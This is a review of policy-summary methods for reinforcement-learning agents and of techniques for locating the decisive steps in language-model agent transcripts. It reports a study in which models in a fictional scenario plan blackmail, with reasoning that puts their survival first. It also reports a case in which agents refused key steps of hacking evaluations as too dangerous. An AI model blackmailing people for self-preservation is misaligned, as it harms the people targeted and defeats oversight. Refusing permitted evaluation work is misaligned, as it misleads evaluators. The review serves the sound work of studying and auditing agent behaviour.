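# Policy summaries of reinforcement-learning agents and automated analysis of language-model agent transcripts

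## What policy summaries and agent transcripts are

A policy summary is a small selection of moments from an AI agent's behaviour, or a short text about that behaviour, which a person studies to judge what the agent will do in general. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise its reward. In *HIGHLIGHTS*, Amir and Amir (2018) showed people two sets of five short video clips side by side, each set from a different program playing a version of Pac-Man, and asked which program they would like to play on their behalf. Each clip covered 40 consecutive positions, so viewers judged each program on 200 positions drawn from 50 simulated games.

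A company might set a coding agent, a language model that reads and edits a code base and runs its tests, to work on ten thousand reported bugs. Each run leaves a transcript, a record of what the model wrote and did and the results it received. In the corpus behind *Graphectory Viewer* (2026), a tool that draws such runs as graphs, 3,973 runs average 35,664 lines and about 3 million characters each. At that rate, the company's transcripts would total 30 billion characters. Ten thousand runs is a modest number by current standards, since Badertdinov and Golubev (2026) analysed 143,209 runs from 125 agent configurations in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*.

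Transcripts are worth reading even though each run is already marked as a pass or a fail, because two agents can solve nearly the same share of bugs in quite different ways. Badertdinov and Golubev compared all 60 pairs of configurations that shared the same surrounding software and had success rates within one percentage point of each other. They used six measures of how the agents worked, including how many actions they took, how much of the run they spent exploring the code, and how often they ran tests. Every pair differed on at least two of the six measures by more than chance would easily explain. When they compared two halves of a single agent's runs in the same way, only 6.4% of the splits showed differences that broad.

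### The vocabulary, in Pac-Man and in code

A state is the situation an agent is in when it chooses an action. In Pac-Man, the state consists of the positions of Pac-Man, the ghosts and the remaining pellets. The actions are the moves available to the player, at most four. Rewards are points: 10 for a pellet, 50 for a larger power pellet, and 200 for eating a ghost, which is possible only for a short time after Pac-Man eats a power pellet. In this version, the ghosts chase Pac-Man with 80% probability and otherwise move at random, so the same move from the same state can lead to different states. States, actions, rewards and these transition probabilities make up a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of an agent acting over time.

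The policy, written π, is the rule that gives the agent's action in each state, or the probabilities of its actions. A trajectory is a sequence of states and the actions taken in them. The action value, or Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. If Pac-Man is in a corridor with a ghost close by on the left and a power pellet close by on the right, moving right brings 50 points and a chance to eat several ghosts, while moving left probably gets him eaten and forfeits any later points. The two action values therefore differ greatly. In an empty stretch of maze, they might differ by only a pellet or two. Amir and Amir's algorithm, HIGHLIGHTS, uses these gaps to pick its clips, which takes little extra computation because the trained player already computes the values.

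All of these terms also apply to language-model agents, though less precisely. A language-model agent is a language model run in a loop, with tools, to carry out a task. *AgentRL* (2025), a framework for training these agents, divides the state into the environment (for a coding agent, the files and running programs) and the text of the run so far. The agent sees only the parts of the environment that its tools have returned. An action is a complete sequence of tokens, the word fragments in which a model writes. The action's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) divides actions into free text, which changes nothing outside the conversation, and tool calls, which fetch information or alter the environment. The reward depends on the task. For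 a coding agent, it often depends on whether the code passes unit tests, which are small programs that check whether the code does what it should.

A step is one turn of the loop, made up of the model's output and the response from the tool or environment. A transcript records one whole run, including the messages, any visible reasoning, the tool calls and their results. It is roughly like a trajectory in Pac-Man, except that it contains what the agent saw and wrote rather than the full state.

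The policy behind a transcript is that of the model, scaffold and settings combined. The scaffold is the software that gives the model its context and carries out its tool calls, and it affects behaviour too. Badertdinov and Golubev found that Claude Opus 4.7 made 37% of its edits with a dedicated editing tool in one scaffold and 92% in another.

Language models first learn to predict text, and developers then usually fine-tune them on example answers. Reinforcement learning comes after that. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes two regimes for a coding model. In single-turn training the model writes one answer and unit tests score it; in multi-turn training it acts in an environment over many steps. The choice of algorithm matters for anyone who later wants action values. Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, trains a second network beside the model to estimate the value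 of a state, meaning the reward to expect from there on average. That is one number per state, which does not tell the possible actions apart. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, drops the second network. It runs the model several times on the same task and scores each run against the group:

advantage = (reward of the run − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If two of eight runs pass their tests, with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, each passing run gets a score of about +1.73 and each failing run about −0.58. Every step in a run, good or bad, then receives that run's score, a weakness that *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) aims to fix. So a language-model agent can finish reinforcement learning without any component that rates one action against another in a given state.

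### The summary problem

The obvious way to show someone an agent is to let it run while they watch. Amir and Amir object that most of what an agent meets is dull (their example is a self-driving car stuck in traffic for an hour) and that people will stop paying attention before anything telling happens. They pose the task as one of selection. From execution traces of the agent, choose a set

T = ⟨t₁, …, tₖ⟩

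of k trajectories, where each trajectory consists of l consecutive states and the actions taken in them:

⟨(sᵢ, aᵢ), …, (sᵢ₊ₗ₋₁, aᵢ₊ₗ₋₁)⟩

The length l provides context, because a single state and its action mean little on their own. For example, a viewer learns almost nothing from one second of driving. The number k is a limit that represents how much time and effort the reader can give. In the Pac-Man study, k was 5 and l was 40.

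This formulation does not specify what makes one set of k trajectories better than another, and most later research addresses that question. Amir and Amir list as criteria the effect a different action would have had, the diversity of the chosen states, and how often the agent is likely to encounter them. They also mention the reverse problem of deciding what the summary must cover and then finding the shortest summary that covers it.

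Selecting which states to show is one of three components in the framework that Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne proposed in *Agent Strategy Summarization* (2018). They developed it in *Summarizing agent strategies* (2019), using a search-and-rescue robot as the running example. The first component, state extraction, means choosing the states to show, such as those in which a wrong move could bring down a building. The second, world-state representation, means choosing how to show them. The robot may reason over raw sensor readings, while its operator needs a map and the likelihood of a collapse in each area. Amir and colleagues expect video to suit physical agents, and text or static charts to suit virtual ones such as an investment adviser. The third component, the interface, lets the operator explore further, for example by asking for the riskiest states or by describing a rescue scenario and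 asking what the robot would do.

The authors distinguish strategy summaries from most work on explainable AI, which explains individual decisions after they are made. A strategy summary comes beforehand and should tell the user how the agent is likely to behave across situations, so that she can choose between agents, work alongside one, or decide how much autonomy to allow it.

### How the two settings differ

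The framework fits transcripts well enough in principle, though the conditions are different. Someone has to choose which of the ten thousand runs, and which steps in them, deserve attention, present them in readable form, and let the reader explore further.

| | Policy summaries | Transcripts of language-model agents |
|---|---|---|
| Action values | Often available from the trained agent | Usually missing |
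| Possible actions | Few; at most four in Pac-Man | Any text or tool call |
| Length and form of a run | Many short moves, easy to watch as video | Often dozens of steps, with up to millions of characters of text |
| Do states recur? | Similar situations keep returning | In narrow workflows yes, in open-ended work rarely |
| Who reads the result | Mostly lay users | Developers, evaluators, other AI systems |
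| Aim | Choosing an agent, or deciding how far to trust it | Finding faults in the agent or in its test |

The row on recurring states leaves out the most disagreement. Pac-Man repeatedly meets the same kinds of danger, and Amir and Amir made states recur more often by describing each situation to the agent with seven features instead of the full board. Language environments don't come with such a description. *State-Centric Decision Process* (2026) starts from the fact that a web browser or code terminal returns raw observations without identifying the agent's state, so somebody has to define the states before any can recur.

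With a good definition of a state, many states recur, at least in some jobs. Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *Bellman Language Models*, studied an agent that helps telephone customers with faults, and reduced each moment of the conversation to four facts: the kind of problem, whether it is fixed, what might block a fix, and which checks remain. Almost every conversation contained messages that the agent had never sent before, but on new tasks it almost never reached a new state. A simple controller that used these four facts without a language model solved 79% of the tasks. The same approach helped little with bug reports for SymPy, a Python mathematics library, where the hard part is writing the edits and few moves can be decided in advance.

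Small text worlds are more like the telephone case. *Gated-BEPO* (2026) reports on ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, and WebShop, a mock online store. By the end of training, 72% of recorded steps in ALFWorld and 81% in WebShop were in states that multiple runs of the same task had reached and left in more than one direction. Fang and colleagues, working with the same two environments, report that exact matching leaves states in groups of one, with nothing to compare them to. Both can be true, because a few frequently visited states can account for most of the steps while many others appear only once. The SymPy result is more relevant to coding agents, and it suggests that methods that rely on seeing the same state many times will work poorly for them.

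Readers and aims differ just as much. Amir and Amir recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, taught them the rules of the game and paid them a bonus of ten cents for each correct choice of agent. People who read transcripts tend to be professionals looking for problems. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the UK AI Security Institute and several partner organisations, describes a case in which models scored unexpectedly low on a set of hacking challenges. Reading some of the failed runs showed that in several the agent had declined key steps, often calling them too dangerous. The low score was in part a measure of willingness, so it would have been misleading as a measure of skill. A score may also be misleading because of a fault in the test itself, such as a missing tool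 or unclear instructions.

The reader can also be an AI agent. With Transluce's *Docent Agent*, a developer describes the kind of failure that matters, and the agent goes through the collection and sorts the failures into groups. The budget k was meant to limit how much a person had to review, and it is not obvious what should replace it when a machine reads first.

### Three jobs under one word

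"Summary" covers at least three different jobs, and it is easy to slide from one to another without noticing.

One job is to describe a single run, including what the agent tried and where it went wrong. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) sorts methods for explaining reinforcement learning by the question they answer, and gives this example of a question about a single run: "In episode 137, which timesteps were critical for the outcome?"

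Describing a collection of runs is a different task from describing a single run, because some faults appear only across many runs. Rachum and colleagues imagine a music recommender that works well except that it answers one query in ten with *The Final Countdown*. The song is fine as a single recommendation, so even a perfect account of one run would not reveal that the system recommends it too often.

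Describing a policy goes further than describing a collection, because a policy also determines what the agent would do in states it did not meet on the tasks it was given. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) formally defines a summary as a mapping from an environment and a policy to a text. In practice, its method logs 50 episodes of each agent and has a language model write the text from them, so it makes claims about a policy based on a collection. HIGHLIGHTS also works from simulated games, but it can use the action values too, which rate moves the agent did not make. A reader who has only transcripts lacks these values.

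It may be possible to infer something about an agent's policy from a collection of its transcripts. Badertdinov and Golubev built a profile of each agent's working habits from half of their code repositories, then tried to recognise the same agent in the other half. Among 111 candidates, the closest match was correct 85% of the time, compared with 0.9% for guessing, which suggests that agents have habits that persist across tasks. They warn that the mix of tasks varied between agents, which may explain part of this result.

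The claim that a coding agent reviews its own changes before finishing can be about one run, a collection of runs, or the agent's policy. For one run, we can check the claim by reading the transcript. For a collection, we have to count the runs in which the agent does this. Badertdinov and Golubev found that Claude Opus 4.8 inspected its work after its last edit in 13% of runs at the lowest reasoning-effort setting and in 67% at the highest. A claim about the policy also has to hold for bugs that nobody has yet given the agent, and the difference between these two rates shows how easily such a claim can fail when a single setting changes.

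Researchers working on policy summaries have mostly aimed at that last kind of statement, using small agents whose action values they could read and human subjects whose understanding they could test. Do their findings about which states to show, and what people learn from seeing them, still hold when the agent is a language model and the evidence is a collection of transcripts?

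## How policy summaries measure the importance of a state

A policy summary shows only a few moments of an agent's behavior. Researchers usually choose these moments by estimating how much the agent's choice of action matters in each state, as Amir and Amir do with the gaps between action values. Researchers have used at least four measures of these gaps, which sometimes rank the same two states in opposite orders.

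### The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm

HIGHLIGHTS builds its summary while the agent plays. It keeps a rolling record of the agent's last 40 states and actions. It also keeps a priority queue, a list ordered by score in which the lowest-scoring item is the first to go, with room for k = 5 clips. After each move, the program goes through these steps:

1. Add the current state and action to the rolling record, and drop the oldest entry if the record is full.
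2. Compute the importance of the state from the agent's action values.
3. Give the state a place in the queue if one is free, or if it scores higher than the lowest-scoring clip, which then drops out.
4. Ten moves later, save the rolling record as the clip for that state. The clip then holds the 29 states that led up to the important one, the important state itself and the 10 that followed.
5. Admit no other state until 50 moves after the last one that entered the queue, so that clips do not overlap.

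The program does this over 50 simulated games, and the five clips left in the queue at the end form the summary. (HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, a variant, also tries to keep similar clips out.)

Because the program decides whether to keep each state as it occurs, it can choose a state just before a more important one. Suppose a ghost closes in on Pac-Man over 20 moves and the importance score rises with each move. The program takes the first state that scores high enough to enter the queue, then skips the peak because it falls within the 50-move gap. The viewer sees the peak only if it comes within the ten moves after the chosen state. Amir and Amir accepted this design because it saves time and memory and can run during the agent's training. *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021) instead uses an offline version, which records 10,000 steps and then picks the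 most important states first.

### Four measures of importance

HIGHLIGHTS scores a state by the gap between its best and worst actions:

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

The formula comes from research on teaching. In *Teaching on a Budget*, Torrey and Taylor (2013) had a trained agent advise a beginner on which moves to make, but only a fixed number of times. They limited the advice, much as Amir and Amir limit the number of clips, mainly because human students would have limited patience. They reasoned that the teacher should save its advice for states where the gap measured by the formula was large, and found that in Pac-Man this gap peaks periodically during a game. They credit the formula to Clouse, who had earlier computed it from a learner's own partly learned values and treated it as a sign of the learner's confidence. Torrey and Taylor used the teacher's fully learned values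 instead, and took the result as the importance of the state.

In the same year as HIGHLIGHTS, Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, introduced a closely related idea. A critical state is one in which it is very important to take a certain action. A car on an empty highway can speed up a little or drift slightly to one side without consequence, but if the vehicle in front slams on its brakes, the car has to slow down at once. Huang and colleagues offer two ways to find such states. One compares the best action with the average over all actions in the set A, and counts the state as critical if the difference exceeds a threshold t:

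maxₐ Q(s, a) − (1/|A|) Σₐ Q(s, a) > t

The other needs no action values. It uses the entropy of the policy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the actions:

H(π(·|s)) = −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s) < t

Entropy is zero if the agent always takes the same action in that state, and highest if all actions are equally likely. Low entropy therefore marks a critical state.

Huber and colleagues introduced the fourth measure when they adapted HIGHLIGHTS to a version of Pac-Man with more actions:

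I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − second-highestₐ Q(s, a)

These measures disagree even about simple cases. Suppose an agent has four possible actions in each of two states. In State A the action values (Q) are 10, 9, 9 and −40, so three actions are about equally good and the fourth is disastrous. In State B they are 10, 2, 2 and 2, so one action is clearly best but none of the others is disastrous. Entropy also requires a policy, so assume a softmax policy, which takes each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where the temperature τ is 1.

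| Measure | State A (10, 9, 9, −40) | State B (10, 2, 2, 2) | Which state ranks higher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest minus lowest | 50 | 8 | A |
| Highest minus mean | 13 | 6 | A |
| Highest minus second-highest | 1 | 8 | B |
| Entropy, in nats (lower is more critical) | 0.98 | 0.01 | B |

Highest minus lowest is the value lost by making the worst possible mistake, and it is much larger in State A. Highest minus mean is the expected loss from a single random move. It is also larger in State A, where one of the four moves is disastrous. The gap to the second-best action is the smallest possible loss from not taking the best one, which is almost nothing in State A and 8 in State B. Entropy describes how settled the agent is on one action rather than measuring loss directly. In State A the agent divides its moves among three good actions, while in State B it takes the best one 99.9% of the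 time.

The entropy ranking also depends on the temperature. At a temperature of 10, entropy is 1.11 nats in State A and 1.31 nats in State B, so State A becomes the more critical state even though the action values have not changed.

It isn't obvious which state a viewer should see. An agent moving at random would avoid the disaster in State A three times out of four but find the good move in State B only one time in four. State B is therefore the harder test of skill, but someone deciding whether to let the agent drive her home might still prefer to see whether it avoids the disaster in State A.

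### Attempts to check the measures

Clifford F, Jay and colleagues (2025), in *Know your Trajectory*, object to the highest-minus-lowest score because of states like A. They argue that a state where the policy is nearly indifferent between several good actions is less critical than one where a single action is clearly superior. They multiply the original score by a second term, for which they try several candidates. One is 1 − H/log|A|, which is 1 for an agent that always takes the same action and 0 for one that moves at random. In the worked example, this term reduces State A's score from 50 to about 15 and leaves State B's at about 8, so State A still ranks first.

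They tested the candidates on LunarLander, a simulated landing task, by ranking whole runs by the average score of their steps. The runs came from all stages of training and included good and bad ones. The top five runs earned an average reward of 117 under the original formula, 121 under the entropy version and 207 under the best candidate. But the second term of the best candidate measures how close the agent is to its goal, which has little to do with how many good actions the agent has. A measure also did well on this test if it picked out the agent's best runs. Amir and Amir want a summary to show important states whether or not the agent handles them well, so a measure that favours successful runs could make their summaries worse.

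Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, use a more relevant yardstick. They define the true criticality of a moment as the reward that the agent would lose, on average, if it took n random actions in a row from that moment and then went back to its policy:

c(t, n) = E[R | policy] − E[R | n random actions from time t, then policy]

R is the total reward from time t onward, with later rewards counting for less. Replaying the game many times from the same moment gives an estimate of the difference. If n = 1, the agent always takes its highest-valued action, and the action values are accurate, this difference equals the highest action value minus the mean. The highest-minus-mean measure, at least, is therefore a prediction that a simulation can check.

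Replaying is slow, so for live use Grushin and colleagues use a score that is quick to compute, based on the gap between the best and worst actions. They say that this score predicts true criticality with only limited accuracy, so they use simulations to convert it into a safety margin. The margin is the number of random actions that the agent can take before its expected loss is likely to exceed a chosen limit. In the Atari game Beamrider, the 5% of moments with the smallest margins contained 47% of the agent's losses. Even a crude score can evidently help a person find many of the important moments, but it is less suited to ruling moments out, since about half of the losses came at other times.

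### The number of actions

Amir and Amir warn that their formula may not be meaningful when an agent has many actions, because the agent will never consider the worst one. The Atari version of Pac-Man that Huber and colleagues used has nine actions instead of four, including diagonals, and "left" and "up-left" often have the same effect. Two of their three agents were clearly biased against certain actions. If an agent rarely tries an action, its estimate of that action's value is unreliable and may be arbitrarily low, so the gap between the best and worst values means very little. Huber and colleagues therefore compared the best action with the second-best instead.

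*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) did the same for Atari Pac-Man but kept the original formula for a driving simulator with five distinct actions. The right measure seems to depend on which actions the agent can take, so someone has to examine those actions before choosing a measure.

The second-best gap can also miss an important state when the two best actions are equally good. If State B had a duplicate of its best action and the agent valued both correctly, the values would be 10, 10, 2, 2 and 2. The gap would fall from 8 to 0, although just as much would be at stake. Septon and colleagues report that agents in Atari Pac-Man often ignored redundant actions and gave them low values, which protected the measure from this problem.

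Harmless actions can distort the highest-minus-mean score. If State A had 16 more actions worth 9 each, its score would drop from 13 to 3.4, even though one action would still lead to disaster. The variance of the action values, which Amir and Amir suggest as a possible improvement, has a similar problem. *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a driving example in which the state may be critical but the variance might be low, because most changes of speed or steering make no real difference. When an action is continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel, the score also depends on how the researcher divides its range. Huang and colleagues used 200 evenly spaced steering commands.

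This problem is extreme for language-model agents because their actions can be any text. In almost any state, a coding agent could write a command that deletes the user's files, so the difference between the highest and lowest action values would be large nearly everywhere. Most good commands can be worded another way that does the same thing, so the gap between the best and second-best values would be close to zero. An average over all possible texts would mostly be an average over gibberish, and entropy would rise whenever the agent could word the same action in several ways. Even with perfect action values, somebody would first have to reduce the possible texts to a short list of actions that differ in what they do.

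### Whose values?

The three value-based measures rely on the agent's own estimates, and Amir and Amir point out that a poor agent may not recognise the states that people consider important. Suppose a half-trained agent has not learned about the danger in State A and values its moves at 10, 9, 9 and 8. The difference between the highest and lowest values is then only 2, so the summary leaves out the moment that would expose the agent's weakness. Amir and Amir suspect that a similar problem made the summaries less useful for their two weaker Pac-Man players, which had trained for 200 and 400 games, compared with 2,000 for the strongest. Clouse interpreted the formula as a measure of the learner's confidence, and for a half-trained agent that interpretation may still be more accurate.

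One remedy is to score the states with another agent's values. In Torrey and Taylor's experiments, the teacher assessed the importance of the states the student encountered. Amir and Amir suggest combining several agents' assessments. Both ideas require other agents that have learned the task well, and these may not exist when a new agent is better than all its predecessors.

A measure based on gaps between action values can miss dangerous states even when the values are accurate. When a collision is unavoidable, every action leads to it, so the values are all about equally low and the gaps are close to zero. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) raises this objection and proposes learning from human experts which states are critical. The agents in Huang and colleagues' highway simulator, for example, could steer but not brake, and they often ended up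 in situations where a crash was inevitable. A value-based measure can still pick out an earlier state in which the agent could have avoided the crash. That state is probably more useful for understanding how the agent went wrong, but a list of dangerous situations made this way will be incomplete.

### Why Huang and colleagues trained with an entropy bonus

Entropy is useful when there are no action values to compare. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) uses it for this reason. But low entropy identifies critical states only if the agent acts more randomly in other states, and ordinary reinforcement learning does not reward it for doing so. An agent trained only to maximise reward may always take the same action in a given state, even when several actions are equally good. Its entropy is then near zero in every state, so they all look critical.

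Huang and colleagues therefore trained their agents with a method called Soft Actor-Critic, which maximises reward and entropy together:

E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) + α H(π(·|sₜ)) ) ]

The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less, and α sets how much randomness counts relative to reward. The agent can collect the entropy bonus by acting randomly in states where the choice of action hardly affects reward, but it commits to the good action where a wrong one would lose more reward than the bonus adds. The weight α acts much like the temperature in the worked example, so changing it can change which states look critical.

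Even with this training, Huang and colleagues found the value-based measure more reliable, because an agent can learn to earn the bonus by exploiting quirks of its environment. One quirk they mention is action clipping, where a simulator treats every steering command beyond some limit as the limit itself. An agent can then spread its probability over many such commands and still turn the wheel the same way every time. Its entropy is high, so the state does not count as critical, although the agent's behaviour is completely fixed. Huang and colleagues say they noticed the difference in reliability in practice but give no figures, so it is unclear how large it was. Their objection to entropy would apply wherever different actions have the same effect.

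### What mistaken critical states reveal

Amir and Amir consider it a limitation that the scores depend on the agent's own judgement. Huang and colleagues make use of this dependence by comparing the states the agent treats as critical with those that a person who knows the task would consider critical. They treat any mismatch as evidence about the agent.

A false positive is a state that the agent treats as critical and the person does not. For example, a self-driving car might treat slowing down as critical even though there is plenty of room ahead. A false negative is the reverse. For example, the car might not treat stopping at a red light as critical. According to Huang and colleagues, both errors show that the agent has failed to learn something fundamental about the task. An agent can also recognise a critical state correctly and then take the wrong action in it.

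These errors can reveal differences between agents that performance statistics barely show. Huang and colleagues trained one highway-driving agent for 10,000 iterations and another for 3,000. The first crashed about once every 700 time steps and the second about once every 640, but the second failed in a few simple traffic situations that the first had learned to handle. To find critical states, the researchers recorded 10,000 time steps of each agent, took the most critical 10%, grouped similar states and kept ten. The first agent's critical states all looked reasonable, while the second's included false positives and tended to come from simpler driving situations.

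The same comparison can help a person decide when to take over from an agent. If she does not consider the current state critical, she can leave the agent alone. If she considers it critical and has seen the agent act correctly in similar critical states, she can trust the agent. If she considers the state critical but the agent does not treat it as critical, she should take control immediately.

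That last case is the hardest to learn from a summary, because a false negative is a state missing from the summary. The viewer has to notice its absence, and a summary of only five or ten states will leave out many important situations anyway. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method places a heavy burden on the user, who has to know the task and generalise correctly from the few states shown. False positives are easier to see, but Huang and colleagues consider them the least serious kind of error.

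They leave open what to do about an agent that performs very well in training but has the wrong critical states. They suspect that people should not trust it, because it probably cannot handle some situations outside its training.

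## Finding the decisive steps in a language-model transcript

Suppose a coding agent works on a bug for 60 steps and fails, and an engineer has ten minutes to find out why. HIGHLIGHTS cannot pick out the decisive steps because it requires action values, which a transcript doesn't contain. Researchers have instead tried running the agent again from a given step to see how often it succeeds, training a second model to predict success, measuring the agent's uncertainty, and asking another language model where the run went wrong.

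### Running the agent again from a step

Rerunning measures importance most directly, and it costs the most. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, define the value of a point in a run as the agent's chance of success if it continues from there:

V(hₜ) = Pr[success | hₜ, π, B − t steps left]

Here hₜ is everything that happened in the first t steps, π is the agent's policy and B is the maximum number of steps. The drop in the chance of success at step t is V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ), the chance just before the step minus the chance just after it.

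Suppose a failed run has six steps, and the engineer reruns the agent 20 times from each point. The last column is for the point after the sixth step, before the agent submits its fix.

| Before step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | After step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes out of 20 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 11 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Success rate | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

The drop at the fourth step is 0.55 − 0.15 = 0.40, far larger than at any other step. Perhaps the agent misidentified the file containing the bug at that step.

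Each rate is an estimate with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 0.11 for 20 reruns when p is near 0.5. The drop at a step is the difference between two such estimates, so its standard error is larger, about 0.14 for step 4. A drop of 0.40 is hard to attribute to chance, but the 0.05 drop at step 3 could easily be noise. Halving the standard error takes four times as many reruns. Explaining one failure with 20 reruns from each step of a 200-step transcript already takes 4,000 runs.

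Researchers first applied this kind of resampling to written reasoning, where there is no environment to restore. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, took ten mathematics problems that a small reasoning model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, with one correct and one incorrect solution to each. They generated 100 continuations at every sentence. The solutions averaged 144 sentences, so each took roughly 14,000 continuations. They scored a sentence Sᵢ by

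importance(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A) ]

where A is the final answer when the model keeps the sentence and A′ is the answer when it writes a different sentence, Tᵢ, in that place. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The condition Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ discards continuations in which the new sentence means much the same as the old one.

Sentences that set out a plan or went back on an earlier conclusion mattered more than sentences that recalled facts or calculated. An older test, which interrupts the model and forces it to answer at once, scores calculations highest. Bogdan and colleagues point out that an earlier plan may already have made a calculation inevitable. Someone who reads only the calculation would then miss the step that determined the answer.

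Simple resampling can also make a sentence look less important than it is, because the model may write the same idea a few lines later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore kept resampling until the idea no longer appeared in the rest of the reasoning. They studied four models in a fictional scenario where the model can blackmail someone. With the simple measure, all kinds of sentences looked about equally important. With repeated removal, the sentences that planned the blackmail looked more important than the rest, while statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" had almost no effect on the outcome. Simple resampling could miss an important step in a coding agent's transcript in the same way, if the agent reaches the same wrong conclusion one step later in most of the reruns.

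For agents that use tools, each rerun also has to start with the right files and installed packages. Shen and colleagues rebuilt these by executing the recorded commands again in a fresh container and comparing every output with the original. Their main agent used the model Qwen3.6-27B, with up to 100 steps per run, on 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports with tests. To save reruns, they concentrated them where the value seemed to change:

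1. Rerun the agent eight times from every fifth step, and from every tenth step after step 50.
2. Where neighbouring points differ by at least 0.25, test points between them until the drop lies between two consecutive steps.
3. Raise the number of reruns to 32 on both sides of the largest drop.
4. Look for the point of no return, the earliest step from which they can be confident that the chance of success stays below 15%.

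Even so, explaining a failed run took 331 reruns on average, including about 55 that served only to check other models' assessments. At that rate, explaining a thousand failures would take about 330,000 reruns.

In the 47 failed runs analysed, the largest drop in successes typically came 28% of the way through, and in 35 of them it came no later than the agent's first edit. In one run, a file search at step 6 turned the agent towards the wrong class, and its successes fell from 9 out of 32 to none. The point of no return came a median of six steps after the largest drop.

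Human readers of other transcripts have also found that failures start early. For *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) had annotators mark three moments in 1,184 failed runs of terminal-based coding agents. The median step was 7 for the decisive error, about 12 for the point where the run became unrecoverable, and about 16 for the first visible sign of failure. "Unrecoverable" means only that the agent did not recover in the recorded run, since nobody reran it.

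Rerunning works only for tasks that the agent sometimes solves, and more computing power will not change this. If an agent never solves a task, the value is zero from the start, so no step can lower it. Yet the bugs that an agent never fixes may be the ones its developers most want to understand. In Shen and colleagues' study, the agent solved 77 of the 150 tasks in all eight attempts and 28 in none. Only 21 fell in the range the researchers chose, which was two to six successes out of eight.

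### What was at stake and what the agent lost

HIGHLIGHTS scores a state by the difference between the values of its best and worst actions, whichever action the agent took, whereas a drop in value measures the effect of the action taken. Suppose an agent is about to change the structure of a database. It succeeds in 60% of runs where it makes a backup first and 10% of runs where it doesn't. It makes the backup in 95% of runs, so its chance of success before this step is 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.575. Making the backup raises that chance by only 0.025, so the step looks unimportant, although HIGHLIGHTS would score it 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50. A summary that shows only large drops in value would leave out steps like this one, where the agent handles a danger well.

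A third measure, the gap between the best action and the one taken, lies between these two. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) use a yes-or-no version of it. They call an error decisive if replacing it with a correct action, and adjusting the later steps to match, would turn the failure into a success. If several errors qualify, they choose the earliest.

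The three measures give different results when an agent has a bad habit. Suppose that, with a certain kind of bug, the agent patches the symptom in 95% of runs and looks for the cause in the other 5%. Patching the symptom leads to success 20% of the time, and looking for the cause 70% of the time. Before the agent chooses, its chance of success is 0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.225.

| What the agent does | Best minus worst action | Best minus action taken | Agent's average minus action taken |
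|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the backup, as usual | 0.50 | 0 | −0.025 |
| Skips the backup | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.475 |
| Patches the symptom, as usual | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.025 |

The drop in value (last column) is almost zero for the habitual mistake, because rerunning compares the agent with its own average. This is a serious weakness for describing a policy, since a mistake the agent makes almost every time is part of its policy.

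Measuring stakes requires running the actions that the agent did not take. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) comes closest to this in its data collection. The researchers saved 1,036 decision points and copied the environment once for each permitted kind of action, such as calling one category of tool or asking the user a question. In each copy, they forced the agent's next turn to be of that kind and then let it finish freely. Sorting actions into a few kinds avoids the problem of free text, at least where someone can list the kinds in advance. The data cover 3,115 outcomes, about three per decision, and each comes from a single run, which is too few to estimate probabilities. Running each of three kinds of action 20 times at each of 200 steps would take 12,000 runs. The researchers collected the outcomes as training data, and using them to choose steps for a person to read would be new.

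### Predicting success without rerunning

Estimating a step's importance would take little compute with a model that predicts the chance of success from the transcript. *Divergent Paths* (2026) grouped an agent's actions and the environment's responses into recurring states and trained a simple classifier for each task on a handful of runs with known results. At best, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.95 on new runs of the same task, meaning that a randomly chosen success received a higher score than a randomly chosen failure 95% of the time. However, the method needs several runs of the same task, and even an accurate classifier's prediction may drop at the wrong step. For example, the predicted chance of success may not change when the agent adopts a wrong theory, then drop sharply when a test fails ten steps later.

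Predictors may also transfer badly between agents. *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 64,380 coding runs from 126 combinations of model and scaffold. Runs with fewer errors were more likely to succeed in 47 combinations and less likely to succeed in 48. An error message can mean that one agent is lost but that another is testing its work properly.

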